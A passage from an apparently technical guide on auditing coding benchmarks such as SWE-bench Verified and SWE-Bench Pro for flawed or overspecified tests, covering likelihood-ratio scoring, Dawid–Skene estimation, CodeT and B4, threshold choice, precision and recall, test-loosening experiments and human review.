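The weighted sum needs no labeled data, and anyone can see why a task scored highly. But a score of 0.84 is not a probability, and different weights would give a different ranking. The sum can also count the same fact twice. Solutions in one cluster behave alike, so a large rejected cluster nearly always comes with concentrated failures.

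Some auditors use rules instead of weights. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, flags an item if all 12 models fail it, if the majority answer consistently contradicts the official one, if the models' votes are badly split, or if the scoring script can't extract an answer from more than half of the responses. Five models from different providers then review each flagged item, and human experts check it if at least three of the models find a problem. This process removed 1,569 items. Rules like these work well as a first filter, but they don't rank the flagged items.

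### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The rejected-cluster calculation in an earlier section used one likelihood ratio, which compares how often a signal appears on flawed and on sound tasks. If the signals are independent among flawed tasks and also among sound ones, the ratios multiply:

odds after all the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃.

Suppose that 15% of tasks are flawed and that the three signals below have these invented rates:

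| Signal | Flawed tasks | Sound tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rejected cluster | 40% | 16% | 2.5 |
| Judge accepts most rejected solutions | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Failures concentrate on one assertion | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |

The odds start at 15/85, or about 0.18. The rejected cluster raises them to 0.44, a probability of 31%. The judge's verdicts raise the probability to 64%, and the concentration of failures raises it to 76%.

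A missing signal is also evidence. If a task has no large rejected cluster, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.71, which lowers the probability of a flaw from 15% to 11%. An auditor who includes ratios only for the signals that appear will overestimate the chance of a flaw on every task where a signal is missing.

The ratios also have to come from similar tasks. Liu found that four models all gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options, but on only 0.4% of competition problems in MATH-500. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence of an error in MMLU-Pro than in MATH-500.

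### When the signals share a cause

The 76% is too high if one cause can produce several signals on a sound task. Suppose a task has a requirement that is easy to misread, and most models' solutions get it wrong in the same way, forming a large rejected cluster. The judge misreads the requirement too and accepts them. The solutions all fail on the assertion that checks that requirement. All three signals are then present even though the test is right.

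In the earlier example of 500 tasks with these rates, a large rejected cluster appears on 30 flawed tasks and 68 sound ones. If the signals were independent, the judge would accept most of the rejected solutions on 20% of the 68 sound tasks. Suppose it does so on half of them, because the misreading that produced the cluster also affects the judge. Both signals then flag 24 flawed tasks (80% of 30) and 34 sound ones. Failures concentrate on one assertion in nearly all of these tasks, so the third signal no longer separates the two groups.

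The chance of a flaw is then 24/58, or 41%. Each signal can still have the overall rates in the table, because the judge would be wrong less often on sound tasks without a cluster. An auditor who measured each signal separately would find ratios of 2.5, 4 and 1.8, and could not tell from them that their product was wrong.

There is good evidence that signals overlap like this. Li found that judges accepted failed patches much more often on issues that few agents had solved. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 model judges labeled items from three language-inference datasets. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one in each dataset. Differences in difficulty between items could explain part of this without any shared misconception, but they also break the independence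 assumption.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured how often three models that answer questions about images made the same mistakes. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling the questions. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every usable answer agreed on an option that the answer key marked wrong. Because the models share errors, the paper uses this agreement only to decide which questions people should review first.

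The safest way for an auditor to reduce the double counting is to treat the whole pattern as one signal and count how often it appears among tasks that people have already checked. If too few tasks have been checked, the auditor can multiply only one ratio from each group of related signals. In the example, dropping the concentration of failures would lower the result from 76% to 64%. That is still well above 41% because the judge and the cluster also overlap.

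It also helps to collect the signals separately. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used agents from the Claude and GPT families to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training models. The agents never saw a task's pass rate, so it couldn't influence their judgment. For each assertion that seemed too strict, each family's agent wrote a *witness* and ran the tests on it. A witness is a patch that follows the task description but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail. On 374 tasks, the agents reviewed each other's witnesses and debated, mostly because they had disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 of them.

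A rejected witness proves that the test enforces the detail. A model still has to judge whether the description allows the alternative, and two model families can misread it in the same way, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Fitting a model to labeled tasks

If people have labeled enough tasks as flawed or sound, the auditor can estimate the weights from the labels. Logistic regression is a common choice:

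*P*(flawed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + ...)),

where each *x* is a signal and the computer chooses the *b* values that best predict the labels. This is closely related to multiplying likelihood ratios, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The difference is that the regression estimates all the weights together, so a signal that mostly repeats another gets a small weight.

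*Beyond Agreement* (2026) shows how much a fitted model can improve on counting votes, although its subject is extracting biomedical terms from text. Of the terms proposed by only one model, 26.6% were right, compared with 94.0% of those proposed by all eight. A model fitted to more information than the vote count ranked a random correct term above a random wrong one 91.0% of the time, up from 75.3% for the count alone. Its probabilities were also more accurate, as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.205 to 0.119.

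Fitting a model to combine the signals takes many labeled tasks. A common rule of thumb is at least ten examples of the rarer outcome for each weight. Four signals would therefore require about 40 confirmed flawed tasks, and a 500-task benchmark may contain only 75. If the labels come only from tasks that an earlier audit flagged, the fitted weights won't reflect what flaws look like in the other tasks.

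Labels from another benchmark may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested ways to detect when two models agree on a wrong answer, and found that detectors trained on other datasets' labels did not beat a simple confidence score that needs no labels.

### Treating the tests as an unreliable rater

All these methods treat the judge's verdicts as an input of fixed quality. Another approach estimates the quality of the judges and the tests together with the correctness of the solutions. It comes from medicine, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers.

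We can apply this to one task by treating each solution as a patient, and the hidden tests and two judges as three observers that each accept or reject the solution. Here *c* is the share of correct solutions, *u*ⱼ is the chance that observer *j* accepts a correct solution, and *v*ⱼ is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For the hidden tests, 1 − *u* is the false-rejection rate *r*, and *v* is the false-acceptance rate *a*.

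The algorithm starts from a majority vote and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. For each solution *i*, estimate the probability *q*ᵢ that it is correct. Let *A*ᵢ be *c* times the chance of the observed verdicts if the solution is correct, and *B*ᵢ be (1 − *c*) times their chance if it is wrong. Then *q*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ / (*A*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ).
2. Use these probabilities to update the rates. The new *c* is the average of the *q*ᵢ. The new *u*ⱼ is the sum of *q*ᵢ over the solutions that observer *j* accepted, divided by the sum over all solutions. The new *v*ⱼ is the same with 1 − *q*ᵢ in place of *q*ᵢ.

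In step 1, the algorithm multiplies the chances of the individual observers' verdicts to get the chance of seeing all of them together. This assumes that the observers' errors are independent.

The pass rate alone can't determine *c*, *r* and *a*. With three observers, though, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts, whose shares give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, *c* and two rates for each observer, so the problem is usually solvable in principle.

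Two judges who always agree will outvote the tests, whether the judges are right or wrong. Suppose that both accept solutions 1 to 10 in the median example and reject 11 and 12. The majority vote then labels only the first ten correct. The tests accepted three of those ten and both of the others, so the algorithm estimates *r* = 7/10 and *a* = 2/2, and the next round changes nothing. These are the true rates if the specification doesn't say what to return for an empty list. But if both judges wrongly think that the specification requires `None`, they also reject solutions 1 to 7, and the estimates become *r* = 0 and *a* = 2/9.

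Twelve solutions are also too few to estimate seven numbers reliably. An auditor can estimate each judge's rates from many tasks at once and let only *c*, *r* and *a* vary between tasks. Researchers use the two-class version to combine model judges, and *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives pseudocode for it.

### Treating programs as unreliable raters

The programs themselves can also be the observers. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to find a trustworthy reference program among ten written by a model. It runs all ten on several hundred generated inputs. For each input, it records a 1 for every program that gives the most common output and a 0 for the others. The algorithm then estimates, for each input, whether the majority or the minority is more likely to be right, and gives each program a reliability score between 0 and 1.

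Their example is a coupon that is valid when the subtotal is at least 25 and there are at least three items. Programs A, B and C are right. D and E wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and F and G wrongly require more than three items.

| Subtotal, items | Accept the coupon | Reject it | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 5 | A, B, C, F, G | D, E | Accept |
| 40, 3 | A, B, C, D, E | F, G | Accept |
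| 25, 3 | A, B, C | D, E, F, G | Accept |

On the third input, two different bugs give the same output, so the majority is wrong. Scoring each program by its average agreement with the pool barely separates the groups, with 13/21 for A to C and 11/21 for the others. Under the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the best explanation of the table is that the minority is right on the third input, because A, B and C always agree with each other while the others are inconsistent. This solution gives A to C a score of 1 and the others 1/3.

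An auditor could add the gold patch to the pool as one more program. If the gold patch scored low while a large cluster scored high, that would suggest the gold patch is wrong. The auditor could also compare each hidden test's expected result with the outputs of the most reliable programs. Dong and colleagues record errors and timeouts as missing data, which the auditor would have to change. In the median example, their method would ignore solutions 1 to 7 on the empty list, the only input that explains why the tests reject those solutions.

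### Scoring solutions and tests together

CodeT, a method from 2023 for picking one of many generated programs, has a model write tests as well as solutions. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by

number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass.

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four solutions and five tests for a function that adds two numbers. Tests 4 and 5 are wrong.

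| Solutions | Tests they pass | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 3 (wrong) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 4 (wrong) | 3, 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

CodeT selects solutions 1 and 2, whereas choosing the solution that passes the most tests would select solution 3. An auditor can use CodeT's selection to find suspect tests, which here are 4 and 5, because solutions 1 and 2 both fail them.

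This works only if the pool contains enough tests besides the hidden ones. In the median example, solutions 1 to 7 pass one of the two hidden tests and solutions 8 to 12 pass both. The scores are 7 × 1 = 7 and 5 × 2 = 10, so CodeT ranks the solutions that pass both hidden tests first. Suppose the pool also contains three tests with the correct medians of the other non-empty lists. Solutions 1 to 7 then pass four of the five tests and score 28. Solutions 8 to 10 pass all five and score 15, and solutions 11 and 12 pass four and score 8. The first group now has the highest score, so the one test it fails, which requires `None`, becomes suspect.

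B4 replaces CodeT's product with a probability calculation. For each group, it supposes that the group's solutions and the tests they pass are correct and that everything else is wrong. It then asks how well this explains the full table of passes and failures. With *N* solutions and *M* tests, the score is

B(*n*₁ + 1, *N*₁ − *n*₁ + 1) × B(*n*₀ + 1, *N*₀ − *n*₀ + *β*) × B(*n*ₓ + *α*, *N* − *n*ₓ + 1) × B(*n*ᵧ + *α*, *M* − *n*ᵧ + 1).

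*n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ are the numbers of solutions and tests supposed to be correct. *N*₁ is the number of pairings of a supposedly wrong solution with a supposedly correct test, and *n*₁ is how many of these pass. *N*₀ and *n*₀ count the same things for supposedly wrong tests. B is the Beta function, B(*s*, *t*) = ∫ *z*^(*s*−1) (1 − *z*)^(*t*−1) d*z* from 0 to 1. It averages over the unknown pass rates. A large *α* favors big groups. A large *β* penalizes explanations in which wrong solutions often pass wrong tests, since a wrong solution would have to match the test's particular mistake to pass.

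For solutions 1 and 2, *n*₁ = 3 of 6, *n*₀ = 3 of 4, *n*ₓ = 2 and *n*ᵧ = 3. With *α* = *β* = 10, the score is 1.20 × 10⁻¹². The other two groups score 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing each score by the total gives a rough probability for each group. The chance that a test is wrong is then the sum of the probabilities of the groups that fail it. This last step extends the method to auditing tests. The result is about 91% for tests 4 and 5, 9% for test 1, and close to 0% for the other two.

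B4 assumes that all correct solutions pass the same tests. This assumption fails on exactly the tasks whose tests are overspecified, because their specifications allow several behaviors. In the median example, solutions 1 to 7 and 8 to 10 are all correct, but the method has to treat one of the two groups as wrong. An auditor therefore still needs to read the specification to decide whether the test for `None` is wrong.

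### When most solvers are wrong

Chen and colleagues also worked out when such selection succeeds. They fixed the tests and let the number of solutions grow. CodeT's chance of preferring a particular wrong group to the correct one then goes to zero if

share of solutions that are correct × tests they pass > share in the wrong group × tests it passes,

and it goes to one if the inequality points the other way. Suppose that 30% of solutions are correct and pass six tests, while 25% share a mistake and pass eight. The products are 1.8 and 2.0, so with enough solutions CodeT will almost always pick the wrong group. Collecting more solutions makes the error more certain.

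B4 does better than CodeT when few solutions are correct, but it still has the same problem. On the hardest set of competition problems, CodeT picked a correct solution 16% of the time, while the best versions of B4 did so 24% of the time. These experiments also excluded every problem that had no correct solution. An auditor can't exclude such tasks, since nobody knows in advance which they are. On those tasks, B4 will still pick a winning group of solutions and treat the tests that group fails as wrong.

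The coupon example shows the same weakness in the Dawid–Skene algorithm. A second, mirror-image explanation fits the table equally well, in which D to G score 2/3 and A to C score 0. The algorithm reaches the correct explanation because it starts from the majority vote, which is right on two of the three inputs. If most programs shared one mistake on most of the inputs, the algorithm would start from mostly wrong answers and rate the correct programs as unreliable.

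Dong and colleagues tested whether shared mistakes mislead their method. It adopted a wrong reference program in 10.2% of cases when all the wrong programs behaved alike, about the same as the 10.0% when they fell into five or more groups. But when they all behaved alike, there were on average only 1.9 wrong programs in a pool of ten. The result is reassuring for small groups of wrong programs, but it is weak evidence about a pool in which eight of the ten share a mistake.

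Generated tests don't reliably fix this, because they can contain the same mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a task that requires selecting at least as many black balls as white ones. One program always selected equal numbers, and its answer satisfied a separately generated description of the correct output. According to the paper, no existing method can both refuse to answer when a task is beyond the model and reliably find a correct solution when correct solutions are rare.

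In an audit, a high score from any of these methods therefore shows that the tests conflict with most solvers' solutions. If a human reader finds that the specification clearly supports the test, that finding should override the score.

### Choosing a threshold

An auditor who has time to check 50 tasks needs only a ranking of all the tasks. The 50 highest-scoring tasks are flagged, and the fiftieth task's score becomes the threshold. A weighted sum is good enough for this, since the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Even a weak ranking saves time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports a hit rate of 23.2% for the top-ranked 10% of cases, compared with 10.2% for random cases. At those rates, an auditor who checked 50 of 500 tasks would find about 12 flaws instead of 5.

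Without a fixed budget, the threshold determines how many questions need checking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flags a multiple-choice question about cybersecurity when at least half of the models choose the same answer and the official answer is different. This rule flagged 1,140 questions, and about a quarter of those checked had a wrong official answer. Requiring 75% agreement would have flagged 405 questions, and requiring unanimity would have flagged 84. Stricter rules reduce the checking but miss every wrong official answer where agreement falls below the threshold.

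Some decisions require a *calibrated* probability, which means that about 70% of tasks with a score of 70% are flawed. If a review takes one hour and finding a flaw is worth five hours, the auditor should review every task with a probability above 20%. Dropping tasks without a review requires a higher threshold. If dropping a sound task does three times as much harm as keeping a flawed one, the auditor should drop only tasks with a probability above 75%. In the earlier example, the auditor would drop the task if they multiplied the ratios, which gives 76%, but would keep it if they allowed for the shared cause, which gives 41%.

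A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a calibrated probability, and the same threshold can correspond to different accuracy for different models. Dong and colleagues adopted a reference program only if its reliability score was at least 0.95. The adopted programs were correct 88.5% of the time when GPT-5.2 wrote them, 69.1% when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did, and 50.1% when Llama 3.1 8B did. An auditor who changes the models in the pool or moves to another benchmark should check a sample of tasks at several score levels before reusing an old threshold.

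## Checking whether flagged tasks are really flawed

A high flaw score shows only that something about a task looks wrong. An auditor can judge how far to trust the flags from the audit's *precision*, the share of flagged tasks that are really flawed, and its *recall*, the share of flawed tasks that it flags. To estimate these, the auditor can run the audit on tasks with known flaws, change a suspect test and see which solutions then pass, or have experienced developers review the tasks.

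### Tasks whose flaws are already known

Aggarwal and Hu's November 2026 study of overspecified tests starts from known cases. It uses two models as judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each reads a task's specification and tests, but not the repository, the gold patch or any solutions. The prompt asks the judge to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The judge then decides whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the evaluation tests.

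To answer, the judge lists what the tests require and marks each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would violate it, or explains why there is none. It then scores the task:

| Score | What the evaluation tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The behavior in the specification, almost word for word |
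| 2 | Also things that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error |
| 3 | One valid visible result among several, such as an exact message or order |
| 4 | How the developers wrote the fix, such as a private method or an unstated name |

The two judges form a panel, which flags a task only if both of them give it a 3 or a 4.

Aggarwal and Hu took their known cases from earlier human audits and public results:

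- 112 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified. All three annotators thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and they found no other major problem.
- 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that a later project repaired because their tests were overspecified. The judges saw the original versions.
- 157 SWE-bench Verified tasks that appear to be fine. All three annotators approved the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions resolved the task with patches that differed from one another.

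The patches had to differ because nearly identical patches could all match the same unstated detail. Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 40% of the tasks, stopped changing it, and then scored the other 206 tasks once.

| Who has to flag the task | Known overspecified tasks flagged | Known fine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
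| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 105 of 112 (94%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

Requiring both judges to agree removed most of GPT-6.1 Sol's false flags, but the panel did no better than Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

The four false flags may not be mistakes. In each case, both judges pointed to a specific choice that the tests require but the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list after removing duplicates. Nearly all the top submissions made that choice anyway, and the label "fine" partly reflects whether models' fixes actually fail. The judges were instead asked whether a reasonable fix could fail. An auditor who mainly wants accurate scores for current models can give such tasks a low priority.

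The panel caught 97% of the overspecified tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the difference to SWE-Bench Pro's longer specifications, which state more names and messages, so more of what the tests check counts as specified. Another possible reason is that the judges may have seen OpenAI's annotations in training, since those are older.

All these cases are fairly clear, so the error rates for borderline tasks could be worse. The tasks known to be fine are also easy for current agents, so the study can't show directly how often the panel flags sound but hard tasks, which auditors most need to distinguish from flawed ones.

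The judges' verdicts were fairly stable. Rerunning the same prompt changed the panel's verdict on 6 of the 138 development tasks. Adding the gold patch changed 5 verdicts, about as many as rerunning did, so it had no clear effect. Replacing the detailed instructions with a single paragraph lowered recall on those tasks from 81% to 72%.

### How often a flag is right

Even a low rate of false flags can produce many of them, because most tasks in a benchmark are usually sound. If *π* is the share of tasks that are flawed, *R* the recall and *F* the share of sound tasks that the audit flags, then

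precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

If 100 of 500 tasks (20%) were flawed, an audit with the panel's rates would flag 89 of them and 16 of the 400 sound tasks, so 85% of its 105 flags would be right. With GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, it would flag 94 flawed tasks and 72 sound ones, so only 57% of its 166 flags would be right. It would find five more flawed tasks than the panel, but someone would have to review 61 more tasks.

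| Share of tasks that are flawed | Precision with *R* = 89%, *F* = 4% | Precision with *R* = 94%, *F* = 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 22% |
| 20% | 85% | 57% |
| 35% | 92% | 74% |

An auditor who moves a method from a benchmark with many flawed tasks to one with few should expect a larger share of the method's flags to be wrong, even if it works just as well.

When Aggarwal and Hu ran the panel on whole benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). These are shares of flagged tasks, which include false flags and leave out missed flaws. Rearranging the definitions gives an estimate of the share that are really flawed:

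*π* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

For SWE-bench Verified, the estimated share of flawed tasks is (23.4% − 4%)/(89% − 4%), or about 23%. This is close to the 23.4% that were flagged because the false flags and missed flaws nearly cancel out. But the measured false-flag rate comes from only 94 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 10%. At 10%, the estimate falls to 17%.

The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from that benchmark that were known to be fine, so they couldn't measure its false-flag rate directly. If recall is 78% and the false-flag rate is 4%, about 42% of the benchmark's tasks would be overspecified. If the false-flag rate is 18% instead, about 29% would be.

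### Naming the right flaw

An auditor can flag a flawed task for the wrong reason. Suppose a test contains a wrong expected value, but the auditor flags the task for vague issue text. The flag is correct, but anyone who acts on the explanation will rewrite the issue and leave the test broken.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) tests auditors on task defects that maintainers acknowledged by releasing a corrected version of a benchmark. In this test, called Task Verification Bench, the auditor sees only the original version and has to identify the defect that the maintainers acknowledged.

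Counting every flag on a defective task as a detection, even when the diagnosis was wrong, overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. When only correct diagnoses counted, GPT-5.4 working in the agent program Codex found 35% to 60% of the defects across three sets of tasks, one from SWE-bench and two from Terminal-Bench. That is good enough to decide what people should check first, but it leaves many defects unfound or misdiagnosed.

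Letting the model run the benchmark's software could also mislead it into blaming its own code for failures the benchmark caused. GPT-5.4 tended to do this, and Gemini was less prone to it. An auditor who has a model investigate failed solutions should probably not tell the model that it wrote them.

Aggarwal and Hu's 89% is the looser kind of recall because they compared only the panel's flags with the labels. Their judges look for one kind of flaw, so a flag is less likely to be correct by luck, but a judge could still object to the wrong line of a test.

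Maintainers' lists of defects are also incomplete, which makes precision hard to measure. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared the findings of their auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. They extracted 21 separate issues from 18 of the repaired tasks. The auditor identified 14 of them exactly and three more partly.

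Only 58% of the auditor's findings exactly matched an issue on the maintainers' list. An unmatched finding may be a false alarm or a flaw that the maintainers missed. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks outside the list. Wang and colleagues reviewed seven of these by hand and fully confirmed 8 of the 11 findings.

### Loosening the suspect tests

Agents' results are consistent with the panel's flags. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. The averages were 41% and 93% for tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, and 16% and 68% for those expected to take more than an hour. But a low pass rate doesn't show that the failed patches were correct.

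Aggarwal and Hu therefore changed the tests. If a test requires an unstated detail, removing only that requirement should let some of the failed patches pass. They took patches from the top 30 submissions, keeping those that failed at least one evaluation test but no regression tests. This left 2,186 patches across 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests for each task. It received the specification, the tests, the gold patch and the judges' findings, but not the failed patches, so it couldn't tailor the tests to them. Its instructions were to loosen the tests only where the specification leaves the behavior open, and to decline to edit if it disagreed with the judges. It couldn't add, rename or delete tests.

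Aggarwal and Hu accepted the edited tests only if they passed three checks:

1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the unrepaired code. This rules out edits that empty the tests completely.
2. The gold patch passes every evaluation and regression test.
3. Patches that resolved the original task still resolve it. This helps to catch edits that add a new requirement.

When a check failed, the model received the test output and could try again, up to three attempts in total. It produced valid tests for 93 tasks, 92 of them on the first attempt, and declined the other 15. The median edit changed 11 lines.

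Aggarwal and Hu then ran the failed patches on the new tests. They also reran the original tests, and counted a patch as newly passing only if they could reproduce its original failure. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed, with every patch on the 15 declined tasks counted as a failure. At least one patch passed on 86 of the 108 tasks.

### What the controls show

Weaker tests accept more patches even if nothing was wrong with the original tests. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the experiment on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Seventy-nine of these tasks had suitable failed patches, 417 in total. In one version, they told the model that reviewers had found the tests fine, but that it must still loosen the one requirement that a differently written correct fix would be most likely to miss.

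In another version, the model received no findings from the judges and could leave the tests unchanged. Aggarwal and Hu used this same prompt for the flagged tasks.

| Tasks | Prompt | Tasks with validly loosened tests | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | With the judges' findings | 93 of 108 | 61% |
| Flagged | Without findings | 82 of 108 | 49% |
| Not flagged | Forced to loosen | 76 of 79 | 29% |
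| Not flagged | Without findings | 0 of 79 | 0% |

Loosening helps more on flagged tasks (61% against 29%), but it also lets many patches pass when the panel sees no flaw. Of the 120 passing patches behind the 29% figure, 96 came from five tasks. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of patches passed.

Aggarwal and Hu examined a few of the newly passing patches from each of the five tasks. In four, the patches fixed the case described in the issue but missed a closely related case that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

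The difference between flagged and unflagged tasks is clearest among those that no submission had resolved. On the flagged tasks, 73% of the patches that Aggarwal and Hu could regrade passed the loosened tests. None of the 30 patches on the unflagged tasks passed, even though the model had been forced to loosen the tests. This is good evidence that the panel can separate broken tasks from hard ones, though 30 patches is a small sample and patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together.

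The size of the edits doesn't explain the result either. On flagged tasks, 77% of the regraded patches passed after edits of one to five lines, compared with 66% after edits of 16 lines or more.

The comparison without findings is partly circular, although its results look even more impressive. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges, so when it loosens the tests it flagged and leaves the others alone, it partly repeats its earlier judgments. A different model or a person would provide a more independent check.

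### Why a patch that now passes may still be wrong

A loosened test can accept code that violates the specification. The three checks can't detect this because they use only the unrepaired code, the gold patch and patches that already passed, and not wrong patches that the original test correctly rejected.

Loosening the test for the task pylint-4661 was justified, but the edit went too far. The issue is a request for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the user's cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. The loosened test accepts any absolute path that includes the name pylint, except the old location and other paths directly in the home directory. All 30 patches passed this version, including one that used the location named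 in the issue. But a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, even though nothing in the issue supports using that location.

An auditor therefore needs to read some of the newly passing patches against the specification. These patches are easiest to confirm when the disputed detail makes no difference to a user. In django-11790, for example, a web form should show the maximum length of a username. The original test requires the program to store the number 255, but a rejected patch stored the text "255", which produces the same web page.

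A harder case is django-12308, where the issue asks for JSON fields to appear as valid JSON on read-only administration pages. The original test also requires a particular display for a dictionary with a tuple as a key, which JSON can't represent. When the model removed that case, all 20 regraded patches passed. One of them, which uses the method the issue suggests, raises an error on the dictionary with the tuple key. The error seems acceptable if the field can never contain such a dictionary, though a cautious developer might still prefer the page not to crash.

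This task also shows the danger of using official test results as labels. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), which studies how well models review other models' patches, assumes the official tests are correct. On django-12308, a generated test accepted an agent's patch that the official tests rejected, and the paper counts this as a failure of the generated test. If the patch failed only because of the tuple key, the generated test may have been right. An auditor who tunes a judge to agree with official results also trains it to reproduce the official tests' mistakes.

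### Withholding one name

To loosen a test, someone has to decide how loose it should be. When the suspected flaw is a hidden name, an auditor can instead change the gold patch and leave the tests alone.

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) checked SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. A program examined every name, file path and fixed value that the tests depend on, looking for any that the description doesn't state and a developer couldn't infer. On tasks set aside to evaluate it, the program had a precision of 89.2% and a recall of 92.9%. It found such names or paths in the tests for 25 of the milestones.

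Ding then withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for that part of the project no longer compiled. The reference solution otherwise passes, so the missing name is enough to explain the failure. A model that implemented the same behavior under another name would fail the same way and get no credit for anything else those tests check.

This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of failure rates, which Ding also reports. Parts of a project whose tests depend on a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of 35 published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts whose tests don't. Other differences between the two groups could explain some of that gap, whereas the experiment changes only the name.

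The experiment proves only that the tests enforce the detail, as a rejected witness patch does in the previous section. Someone still has to judge whether a developer could have known the name.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) finds names worth testing by comparing the gold patch with the changes to the tests. It selects each new name that one defines and the other uses. Names that appear only in the gold patch don't matter, because the tests never refer to them. In a sample of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose gold patches introduce new names, 66 had at least one selected name. Many of these 66 tasks aren't flawed, since SWE-Bench Pro's instructions often state the names. The auditor can search the specification for each selected name and test only the missing ones.

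Ding also audited four other benchmarks. Unstated dependencies affected a third or more of the tasks where the specifications were release notes or summaries written by a model, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. An auditor can therefore use how the tasks were prepared to guess beforehand what share are flawed.

### Review by people

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had both agents and people review the flagged tasks, and compared the results.

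For the agent review, Codex-based agents with access to each task's repository and software environment could run tests, study the project's conventions and look for common failures among the models' attempts. They could also check whether nearby code specified something that the prompt left out. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged to be broken.

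For the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. OpenAI trained them on the kinds of flaws and on difficult cases. They read the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch, and formed their own judgment before seeing the automated analysis. They then assigned a label and a severity, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. Reviewers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

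Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so they must agree that at least 163 are broken (200 + 249 − 286), and they could agree on as many as 200. OpenAI reports that the reviewers' judgments overlapped with 74% of the categories that the agents assigned, so even when both reviews found a problem, it wasn't always the same one.

The human reviewers and the agent review differed most on weak tests. The humans mainly faulted low coverage in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, while the agent review did so in only 4.1%. They were also more likely to give a task several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative. That is plausible, but the human reviewers may also have been too ready to find fault, and the audit has no tasks already known to be flawed or sound to settle the question.

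The human total of 249 also depends on how one combines the five opinions on each task. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet the total leaves out 37 of them. OpenAI combined the two results into an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Aggarwal and Hu's panel flagged a similar share, 35%, but it looked only for overspecified tests, while OpenAI also included weak tests and misleading prompts.

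### Why auditors should also review tasks that nobody flagged

OpenAI's reviewers examined only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither review could find flaws in the other 445. If 10% of those were also broken, the benchmark would have about 44 more broken tasks, and the human reviewers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same gap, since it covered only tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently.

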